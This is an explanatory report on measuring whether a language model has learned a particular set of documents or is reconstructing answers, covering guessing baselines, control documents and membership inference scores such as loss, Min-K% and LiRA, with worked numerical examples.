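# Measuring whether a language model knows a set of documents or only reconstructs plausible answers about it

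## What it means for a model to know a document

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a large body of text, its training data, and its numerical parameters, or weights, come to store many facts in the process. Developers rarely publish a full list of the training data, so a publisher who suspects that a company used its books, or a researcher who worries that a model has already seen her exam questions, has to test the model itself. Each has a particular set of documents, the corpus, and wants to know what the model learned from it. They can ask the model questions about the corpus, but a correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have reconstructed it without knowing the documents.

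In an invented example, a port authority's annual report says the port handled 418,260 containers, 3.7% more than the year before. A model asked for the total answers 418,260. It may have learned the figure from the report in its training data. It may never have seen the report but have seen a newspaper story with the same total. Or it may have seen neither and added up four quarterly totals from a statistics office: 98,410, 104,905, 109,320 and 105,625. It could also have come close by applying the growth rate to the previous year's total, 403,337, although a rate rounded to 3.7% only narrows the answer to a range of about 400 containers.

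A model can also answer correctly by guessing. A blind guess at a six-digit number is almost always wrong, but few questions require such a specific answer. If the question is whether a port's traffic rose or fell, a model that has read about other ports can guess "rose" and often be right.

### Exposure, memorization, knowledge and reconstruction

Four terms distinguish these cases. Exposure means that the report, or a close variant of it, was in the training data. Memorization means that the model has stored the text well enough to reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Knowledge of a corpus means that the model can pick the corpus's true statements over plausible false ones because it learned them, however the question is worded. Reconstruction means that the model produces a plausible answer from general patterns, other sources or cues in the question, without having learned the document.

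A model that learned one of the report's figures from a newspaper story is hard to classify. It knows something that is in the report, but as far as the report is concerned, it has reconstructed the content from another source. Evidence that a model knows something doesn't show where it learned it, so an auditor who wants to identify the source needs separate evidence of exposure.

Researchers have not always defined knowledge this way. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) defines a model as "knowing" a string of text if someone can extract it by interacting with the model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a more exact test, which gives the model the words that precede a passage in the training data and checks whether its most likely continuation is the passage itself. This is a good test of memorization, but it misses most of what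 a model read and reveals little about what the model can do with the passages it does detect.

A language model seldom memorizes a text it was trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in 0.74% of cases.

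Exposure to a document does not guarantee knowledge of it either. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with short documents about invented things, such as a spice made from celery stalks. On questions with four options, accuracy was 34% for facts that were absent from training and 96% for facts that appeared about 1,000 times. The steepest gains came in the first 300 exposures, but a handful of exposures helped little. For a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in one language was worth only 0.9% as much for questions in the other as an exposure in the language of the question. These are small models, and the figure rose to 5.9% at 7 billion parameters, but training on a port report in Arabic could evidently add little to a model's score on an English test. Models also forget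 facts. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model that learned and forgot facts throughout training, in a pattern that the frequency of a fact alone did not explain. Earlier experiments summarized in *Facts in Stats* (2025) suggest a mechanism in which each exposure makes a small change to the weights that fades unless the fact appears again.

A model can memorize a document and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models predicted the start of each biographical detail with over 99% accuracy but failed nearly all the test questions. They had learned to predict a person's employer, for example, from the preceding sentences and hardly at all from the person's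 name. Training on five versions of each biography, with varied wording and order, raised accuracy on the test questions from 9.7% to 96.6%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a milder form of this effect in newer models, which applied and combined facts less accurately after training on one repeated statement than after training on varied examples. So a model might complete the port authority's sentence perfectly but fail to answer "How busy was the port that year?"

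Much larger models show a similar gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia text leading up to it. They count it as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models reason before answering cut that to 11–12%. A wrong answer to one direct question therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

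A model that has memorized a passage must have been exposed to that passage, but not necessarily to the document in which the auditor found it. Cooper and colleagues needed books that Llama 3.1 could not have seen, and their choices included *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that recites those lines has memorized the poem and need not have seen the novel. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) goes further, arguing that word-for-word completion does not establish that a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen texts had near-duplicates in the training data. Because exposure, as used here, includes close variants, their objection carries weight, but it does not help an auditor who wants to attribute the memorization to one particular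 copy.

### Token probabilities

Reconstruction would be a minor nuisance if models fell silent about documents they had never seen. They do not, and the reason lies in how they handle text. A model splits text into tokens; "418,260" might become "418", a comma and "260". At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of these token probabilities:

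P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Because such products quickly become tiny, researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is zero for text that is certain and becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely. A model that never saw the report but has a fair idea of the port's size might give "418" a probability of 0.02, the comma 0.98, and "260" 0.001, since the thousand possible endings are about equally likely. The product is about 0.00002, and its natural logarithm is −10.8. A model that learned the figure might assign 0.6, 0.99 and 0.9, for a log-probability of −0.6. Longer answers add more negative terms to the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so many tests divide that sum by the number of tokens.

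### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

Training adjusts the weights to give real text a high probability. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that does this well must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as a container total or what somebody had for lunch. It does not apply to systematic facts, which a model can work out, such as that 418,260 is larger than 403,337.

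Take all the arbitrary facts of one kind in the training data. If many of them occur only once, there must be many others that did not make it into the data at all. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool of statistics, puts a number on this. The chance that the next fact from the same source will be a new one is roughly the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of facts sampled, counting repeats. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Now consider a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies of real text. Real text keeps bringing up new facts, so the model must reserve about the same share of its own probability for statements it has never seen. It has no means of telling which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true: for one correct container total there are hundreds of thousands of similar numbers that are wrong.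 Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore lands on falsehoods. In outline,

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies of real text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to hold back, at some cost in calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, which rewards guessing. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, it gave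 three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Experiments support the general relationship, but not the exact formula. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of falsehoods rose from about 0 to about 50%. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved under similar assumptions that more data alone cannot eliminate falsehoods as long as the model assigns probability to statements outside its data.

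The theory's weakness here is that it assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In practice, a yearly total is far more likely to be close to last year's than ten times as large. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. Models trained on chemical formulas and DNA sequences produced some correct results that dated from after their training data, and they produced more of them when more facts appeared only once in that data. The tendency that leads a model to invent specifics therefore also produces true statements about documents it never saw, so a precise figure in a fluent answer is almost no evidence that the model saw the document.

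### Knowledge as ranking

A usable definition of knowledge should not hang on a single answer, which may change with the phrasing of the question or with the luck of random sampling. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one based on ranking, as part of a search for knowledge that models hold but do not state. Choose a scoring method S, for instance the log-probability of an answer. Collect correct answers to a question and plausible wrong ones, or decoys, and form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Then

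K(q) = number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(wrong) ÷ number of all pairs

and the degree of knowledge of the fact, K, is the average of K(q) over rewordings of the question. A value of 1 means that the model ranks every pair correctly under every wording; coin-flipping gives 0.5.

For the port question, the accepted answers are "418,260" and "418,260 containers", and the decoys are 402,115, 409,870, 421,530 and 437,900. Pairing each accepted answer with each decoy gives eight pairs. If the accepted answer scores higher in seven of them, K(q) is 0.875. If it scores higher in only five when the question is reworded, K(q) for that wording is 0.625, and K, the average over the two wordings, is 0.75.

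But a model can also rank the answers well by guessing. Suppose a model has never seen the report but has learned last year's total and that ports usually grow by a few percent a year. It rejects 402,115 as a decline and 437,900 as too large a jump, ranks the other two at random, and on average scores 0.75 as well. Gaber and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested models on invented facts about people with common names. Models that had never been exposed to those facts chose the right option 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They suspect that facts about real namesakes had leaked in, or that the questions were flawed. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that related facts in the training data can be enough for an educated guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that places Astrid Lindgren's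 birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish.

Gekhman and colleagues limited the effect of guessing by asking only about things that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a band's record label. (They also used a single wording per question, so they did not test averaging over rewordings.) An auditor has less choice of questions, because the corpus fixes the facts. K is informative only when compared with a guessing baseline, the score the model would have got on the same questions had it never seen the corpus.

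### Error rates and levels of access

Tests of exposure need their own measures. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. Most such tests give each text a score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The measure resembles K but compares texts instead of answers. To classify a single text, the tester must also set a threshold and consider the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the test wrongly classifies as members.

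The two measures can rank the same tests differently. In their Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues also tried continuations of only 10 tokens. The model exactly reproduced 7.54% of those from members and, by their estimate, 1.84% of those from non-members. Exact reproduction then has an AUC of about 0.53 as a membership test. With 50 tokens, the rates are 0.74% and 0.04%, and the AUC drops to about 0.50, which is close to chance. Yet a positive result from the longer test is much stronger evidence, because members trigger it about 18 times as often as non-members, compared with four times for the shorter test. The only supposed non-member that triggered the longer test turned out to have been in the training data. A low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high AUC when the accusation is about one document.

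What a tester can compute depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they see only the text it produces. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test for this setting, which gives the model the start of a document, samples many continuations and measures how closely they match the real one. Gray-box access adds token probabilities, which are enough to compute the simplest form of the ranking score K. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. A port authority that questions a commercial chatbot will usually have only black-box access.

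## Estimating what a model could guess without the documents

Suppose the port authority writes 200 four-option questions about its annual report, and a chatbot answers 55% of them correctly. Picking options at random would yield 25%, but a language model rarely has to pick at random. The authority can't tell how much of the report the chatbot learned, if any, until it knows the guessing baseline, which is the score a model could get on these questions without the report.

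The nominal chance rate often far underestimates what a model can guess without the documents. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test with four options, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, where ten options put chance at 10%, it scored 41%. It scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options a language model had written from documents. This matters for audits because having a language model write the questions is the easiest way to turn a corpus into a test. Asking for free-form answers, as Chandak and colleagues recommend, removes the cues in the options but leaves those in the question.

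### The correction for guessing

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *g* the guessing baseline and *k* the share of items the model knows. If it answers every known item correctly and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, then

a = k + (1 − k) × g

and solving for *k* gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With a = 55% and the nominal g = 25%, k is 30/75, or 40%. If g is measured at 40% instead, k is 15/60, or 25%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, but the estimate of what it knows drops by more than a third. There is also sampling error. If the 55% and the 40% each come from 200 independent questions, the 95% margin around k = 25% is about 14 percentage points either way.

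Examiners used a special case of this formula long before language models existed. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. When nobody skips a question, dividing this score by the number of questions gives *k* with *g* = 1/C. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example, someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will get about 5 right and 10 wrong. This gives a corrected score of 1⅔ known answers. Setting *g* to the true guessing rate of one third reduces the score to zero.

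A measured baseline still requires an assumption, which is that the items a model knows would have been as easy to guess as the items it doesn't know. Call the two guessing rates g₁ (known items) and g₂ (unknown items). The baseline over all questions is then k × g₁ + (1 − k) × g₂, while accuracy is k + (1 − k) × g₂. Subtracting one from the other leaves

a − g = k × (1 − g₁)

so the formula returns k × (1 − g₁) / (1 − g) instead of *k*. Suppose the model really knows 25% of the items, and that g₁ is 70% and g₂ is 30%. The baseline is 40%, accuracy is 47.5%, and the formula gives 12.5%, half the true share. If known items are harder to guess than the others, the formula errs the other way: with g₁ at 10% and g₂ at 50%, it gives 37.5%.

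Underestimates are probably more common, because a fact that many sources repeat is both easier to learn and easier to guess. An auditor can reduce the error by grouping the questions by how easy they are to guess and applying the formula within each group. The plain difference a − g is also worth reporting, because it doesn't depend on this assumption. It estimates the share of questions that the model got right only because it had learned the answers.

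### Models trained before the corpus existed

The most direct way to measure *g* is to put the same questions to a model whose training ended before the corpus existed. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this with small models that come in yearly versions, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. They asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, here the probability that a model rates a random quarter with growth above 2% higher than a random quarter with growth below it. When each question went to a version whose training had ended before the outcome was known, the AUC was 0.48, about chance. But one fixed version, trained on text up to 2011, scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes it could not have known. Asking whether the Federal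 Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date proved useless as a test of memory, because models that could not know the answer scored as high as 0.79. Arunkumar and colleagues could not establish how.

Older models are often smaller, and smaller models tend to guess less well. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that larger models generally did better when given only the answer options. In the growth test, six of seven modern models beat the versions that could not have seen the outcomes, which Arunkumar and colleagues take as evidence of memory. But some of the modern models were up to nine times as large, so better guessing may explain part of their lead. Another comparison held size and training method fixed and compared outcomes a version could have seen with outcomes it could not, but it was too imprecise to detect any memory.

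An auditor can adjust for the models' different guessing ability by also asking both about documents that neither has seen. Suppose the older model scores 34% on the port questions. On the unseen documents, it scores 33% and the newer model scores 39%. Adding this 6-point difference to the older model's 34% gives the newer model a guessing baseline of about 40% on the port questions. This assumes that the newer model's advantage is the same on both sets. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem by comparing two that differ only in their exposure to the corpus.

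An older model also wasn't trained on anything else published that year. A newer model trained on the newspapers but not the port's report will score higher, and the formula will count the difference as knowledge of the report.

### Control documents

The auditor can instead keep the same model and ask similar questions about control documents, which the model cannot have seen. Its score on these questions is *g*. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) used both control documents and an older model to test whether GPT-4o recognized paragraphs from paywalled technical books. The controls were books published after GPT-4o's training ended. Recognition scores separated the earlier books from the controls with an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o and just above 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

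Publication after the training cutoff is often the only guarantee that a commercial model has not seen a text, but it makes the control documents newer than the originals. If a port's traffic rose in the year of the original report and collapsed the next year, a model that guesses "rose" will do well on questions about the original and badly on questions about the next year's report, without having read either. Unpublished reports from the same year as the originals would be better controls. The same people or the same program should write both sets of questions, with the same kinds of answers and decoys.

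Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* how closely researchers can match documents when they control the training. They sorted texts by source and length, ranked them by how well the model already predicted them, and paired neighbors in the ranking. They then randomly chose one text from each pair for the training data. They also searched the model's earlier training data for passages of 40 words or more shared with the texts meant to be new to it, and replaced 156 candidates.

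An auditor who cannot randomly assign documents to the corpus and the controls can still test whether the two sets are alike. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference, describes a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, without any output from the language model. It could tell supposed training texts from texts outside the training data in several published test collections, often by the years they mentioned. If such a classifier can separate the corpus from its controls, one set may also be easier to guess than the other.

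Training on a corpus changes how a model handles similar texts, so it affects even well-matched controls. Banaei and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same data minus the inserted texts. Inserting a scientific paper raised its log-probability by 0.0232 per token more than that of its matched control. But papers they never inserted also gained 0.0421 per token, nearly twice as much.

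Training on documents can also raise accuracy on questions about documents the model never saw. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents about 100 invented events, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents about two thirds of the events. Accuracy on four-option questions rose from 31.9% to 45.3% for the events in the training documents and from 30.5% to 43.4% for the remaining third. k is 20% if the baseline is the score before training, but only 3%, which is within sampling error of zero, if the baseline is the score on the held-back events after training.

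Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 20% includes everything the model gained from the training, such as familiarity with the documents' style and with the sort of answer the questions call for. For example, one wrong option, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often ranked it first until it was trained. The 3% is the better estimate of what the model learned about the particular events, so it is closer to what this report means by knowledge of a corpus, which is knowledge of its particular statements.

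### Invented entities and missing questions

If the questions are about invented entities, the model cannot have seen the answers, and this method needs no second model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' model still scored about 31% on such questions before training, even though the researchers had removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without the documents. Some wrong options were easy to rule out, such as a book title as the answer to a question about a person.

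A baseline measured on invented entities is usually too low for a real corpus. A model can roughly estimate how much traffic Rotterdam handles, but it has no basis for estimating the traffic of an invented port. The auditor can narrow the gap by including background in the question, such as the previous year's total. An invented entity that resembles a real one can instead make the baseline too high, as happened when common names let Gaber and colleagues' untrained models score 60%.

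Showing a model only the options, without the question, measures the cues in the options. This misses any cues in the question, and the model can still use knowledge that the baseline should exclude. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried this on 12 models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, some answers relied on superficial oddities, but more often the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to infer the question, they inferred it correctly in 83% of the cases where their answer was right and 9% of those where it was wrong. A model that has learned the port's report could likewise infer the question from four container totals and answer from memory. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed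 questions, therefore flags an item only if models can answer it from the options and the question they infer is not the real one.

The wording of the instructions also affects the baseline. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions about images without providing the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. When one of them, GPT-5.1, was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests tried. An auditor who asks a model to "just guess" may therefore set the baseline too low.

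Training a model to guess avoids this problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and the average radiologist on new questions. An auditor could train a similar model on questions about control documents. It may guess better than the audited model would, so the resulting estimate of *k* would be conservative.

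### Six models without the documents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to interpret correct answers given without documents. It presents 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF files for agents, which are models that search and read in many steps. To see how many answers required the files, the researchers gave six leading models of the time the test questions without the documents and told them to guess.

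| Model | Correct answers | Of these, yes/no or two-option | Of these, classed as memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 32 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 29 | 24 (4.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 27 | 21 (4.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 32 | 33 (6.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 34 | 41 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 27 | 20 (4.0%) |

The average score was 11.2% of all test questions. The study attributes about 3 points of this to luck on questions with two possible answers and the remaining 8 to memory of training data.

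The allowance for luck is too small. It is half the number of two-answer questions a model got right, but it should be half the number the model was asked. A model that guessed at random on 60 of these questions would get about 30 right, and this method would attribute 15 of those to memory. The study reports that the models got more than 50% of these questions right, so some knowledge may have contributed. But the prompt told them to answer yes/no questions at random, which makes that result hard to interpret.

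The other correct answers, 5.1% of questions on average, count as memorized only because the question had more than two possible answers. This classification doesn't rule out inference or other sources. A model sorted the questions by form, which doesn't show how the six models being tested reached their answers, and the prompt had encouraged those six models to guess from common patterns. One answer classified as memorized expands the Afghan ministry abbreviation MOTCA to "Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation", and a model could work out much of that from the letters. Another, that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934, is hard to get without having read it, but the model may have read it somewhere other than the PDF in the collection.

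In a test of reading, any answer that a model can give without the documents is a nuisance, whatever its origin. The origin matters a great deal in an audit, because a model that may have seen the corpus can still use any memory of it when the documents are withheld. Its score on the no-document test is therefore *a*, the raw accuracy, and cannot serve as *g*.

### Answers that are knowable in principle

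A baseline is an average over many questions. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, worked at the level of single tokens. They wanted to separate a model's uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic, from uncertainty due to the many ways a text could continue, which they call aleatoric. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A model that has never heard of Vänern may be unsure in both cases. Its entropy, a standard measure of how widely it spreads its probability, is then high in both:

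H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *t*.

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a proxy for the truth. Where a small model's prediction of a token was uncertain, they labeled the uncertainty epistemic if the large model's prediction was nearly certain and aleatoric if it was also uncertain. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUC of 0.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy alone. A probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.79 on computer code. These results exclude borderline tokens; including them lowered accuracy in the Wikipedia test from about 85% to about 75%.

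A second method needed no training. The researchers showed the small model the same text twice, the first time with one of its own candidate tokens filled in, and checked whether it repeated that token. They expected a model that lacked a fact to copy more readily than one completing an open-ended sentence. The test distinguished the two cases with AUCs of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but was barely better than chance for Pythia, another family of models.

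Ahdritz and colleagues tested LLaMA on Wikipedia articles created after the models were trained, so the large model's confidence could not come from having memorized those articles. It came from other sources or from inference, that is, from reconstruction. The label "knowable" here means that a stronger model could fill in the answer. Some labels are wrong because the large model has gaps in its knowledge.

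Later work still distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or randomness, but the two remain hard to measure separately. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that token probabilities or entropy alone cannot separate them. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses only whether a model knows enough to answer a given question, and it assumes that its test questions contain little ambiguity. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to train probes that predict when a model will be wrong. Training on models deliberately made less knowledgeable improved the probes in 11 of 12 settings, while training on ambiguous questions improved them in 8. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) estimates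 epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among different plausible settings of a model's weights, using an approximation that takes little enough computation for large models. Such measures can flag questions on which a model is probably guessing, but they do not show where a confident answer came from.

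## Membership inference on a single document

Membership inference uses the probabilities a model assigns to the document's own text, rather than its answers to questions. Training raises the probability of the texts in the training data, so a document should be slightly more probable under a model that trained on it. The port authority could run its annual report through a model, record the probability of every token and check whether the text as a whole is more probable than expected.

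A language model assigns high probability to a formulaic report whether or not it was trained on it. Most of the tests that follow, which privacy researchers call attacks, are meant to separate the effect of training from the effect of text that is easy to predict. Nearly all of them need token probabilities, and so at least gray-box access.

### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the text's *n* tokens:

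L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The tester calls a text a member if its loss falls below a threshold. If the model gives a text's five tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.51, −0.69, −3.00 and −3.91. The loss is the negative of their average, 1.64. Some papers instead report the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 5.2, and it ranks texts in the same order as the loss.

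*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* corrected for easy text with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

zlib score = L(x) / size of x after compression

A page that repeats one sentence has a low loss, but it compresses to almost nothing, so dividing the loss by the compressed size raises its score. A low loss on text that compresses badly is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data. Compressed size grows with length, while the loss is an average per token, so long texts get lower scores than short ones, and scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

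*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/m) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the *m* least probable tokens

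With K = 40, Min-K% keeps the two least likely of the five tokens in the example above, and their log-probabilities average −3.45. If training had raised both to a probability of 0.2, Min-K% would have risen by 1.84, while the average over all five tokens would have risen by only 0.74. The usual setting is K = 20.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they are made up of common words. The paper's alternative, DC-PDD, adjusts each token's probability for how common the token is in general text.

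Min-K%++ compares each token with the other tokens that the model considered at the same position:

z(xₜ) = (log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's predictions at that position, and σₜ is the standard deviation of that log-probability. The score averages the lowest K% of the z values. For example, a token with a probability of 0.05 has a z of −3 if the model gave 0.9 to one alternative and 0.05 to another, because one alternative was much more likely. If the model instead spread its probability over ten tokens at 0.05, including this one, and a hundred at 0.005, z is +1 because no other token was more likely. The calculation needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which developers of closed models do not provide.

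Other attacks alter the text or its context. The neighborhood attack subtracts the average loss of slightly edited copies from the loss of the original. ReCaLL prefixes the text with an unrelated passage that the model has not seen and measures how much the text's log-probability changes.

A second model offers a more direct correction for difficulty. The reference score is

L(x; target model) − L(x; reference model)

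so a text that both models find easy gets no credit for being easy. The reference model should have trained on the same kind of text but not on the same documents. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found such a model hard to come by, because developers all collect their data from the same web. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly, and combining them did not help.

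### WikiMIA and its failure

To measure an attack's error rates, researchers need texts that are certainly in a model's training data and others that certainly are not. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* introduced a test collection, WikiMIA, whose members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates has probably seen the members and cannot have seen the non-members. On WikiMIA, Min-K% beat the best earlier score by 7.4% in AUC.

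Later attacks did better still. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) ran nine attacks on WikiMIA against a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.69 for the loss, 0.91 for ReCaLL, and 0.97 for a variant of ReCaLL that also uses known members.

Duan and colleagues removed the gap in dates. They tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, using the same sources for both. On the largest model, the best of five attacks, the reference comparison, had an AUC of 0.56 across the whole Pile, and the other four had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.52. GitHub code was the only one of seven sources on which any attack exceeded 0.6. When the researchers restored the gap by taking the Wikipedia non-members from articles created since August 2023, the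 reference comparison's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

They offer two reasons for the poor results on matched data. First, developers train large models on enormous collections and show them most texts about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. Attacks worked better on models trained on the same data several times. Second, unseen texts share many phrases with the training data.

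Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed that the earlier successes had little to do with the models. They tried to tell members from non-members without querying a model. One method calls a text a member if all the dates it mentions fall before a cutoff. Another trains a classifier on 80% of the texts, with the words each text contains as features, and tests it on the rest. A third looks for rare words and phrases that occur mostly in members.

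At a false positive rate of 5% on WikiMIA, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, the date rule 52.3%, and the word classifier 94.7%. On each of the eight test collections examined, one of these blind methods beat the best reported attack, even though some of the collections' makers had tried to remove such differences. Even a one-month gap left differences in a collection that compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose submission deadline fell that month.

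Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations cannot show whether a model leaks its training data. An attack might detect membership as well as dates, but a WikiMIA score cannot separate the two.

### Attacks with many reference models

The near-chance results might have meant only that the attacks were weak. The strongest ones train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, records the text's loss under each model, fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text and another to the losses of the models that didn't, and computes

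Λ = probability density of the target model's loss if it trained on x / density if it did not

Suppose a text's loss averages 2.90 in models that trained on it and 3.00 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss on the text is 2.92, the likelihood ratio is about 3.3 in favor of membership. It no longer matters how easy the text is to predict, because both loss distributions are specific to that text.

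Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference on a scale that no auditor could match. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of web text collections, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

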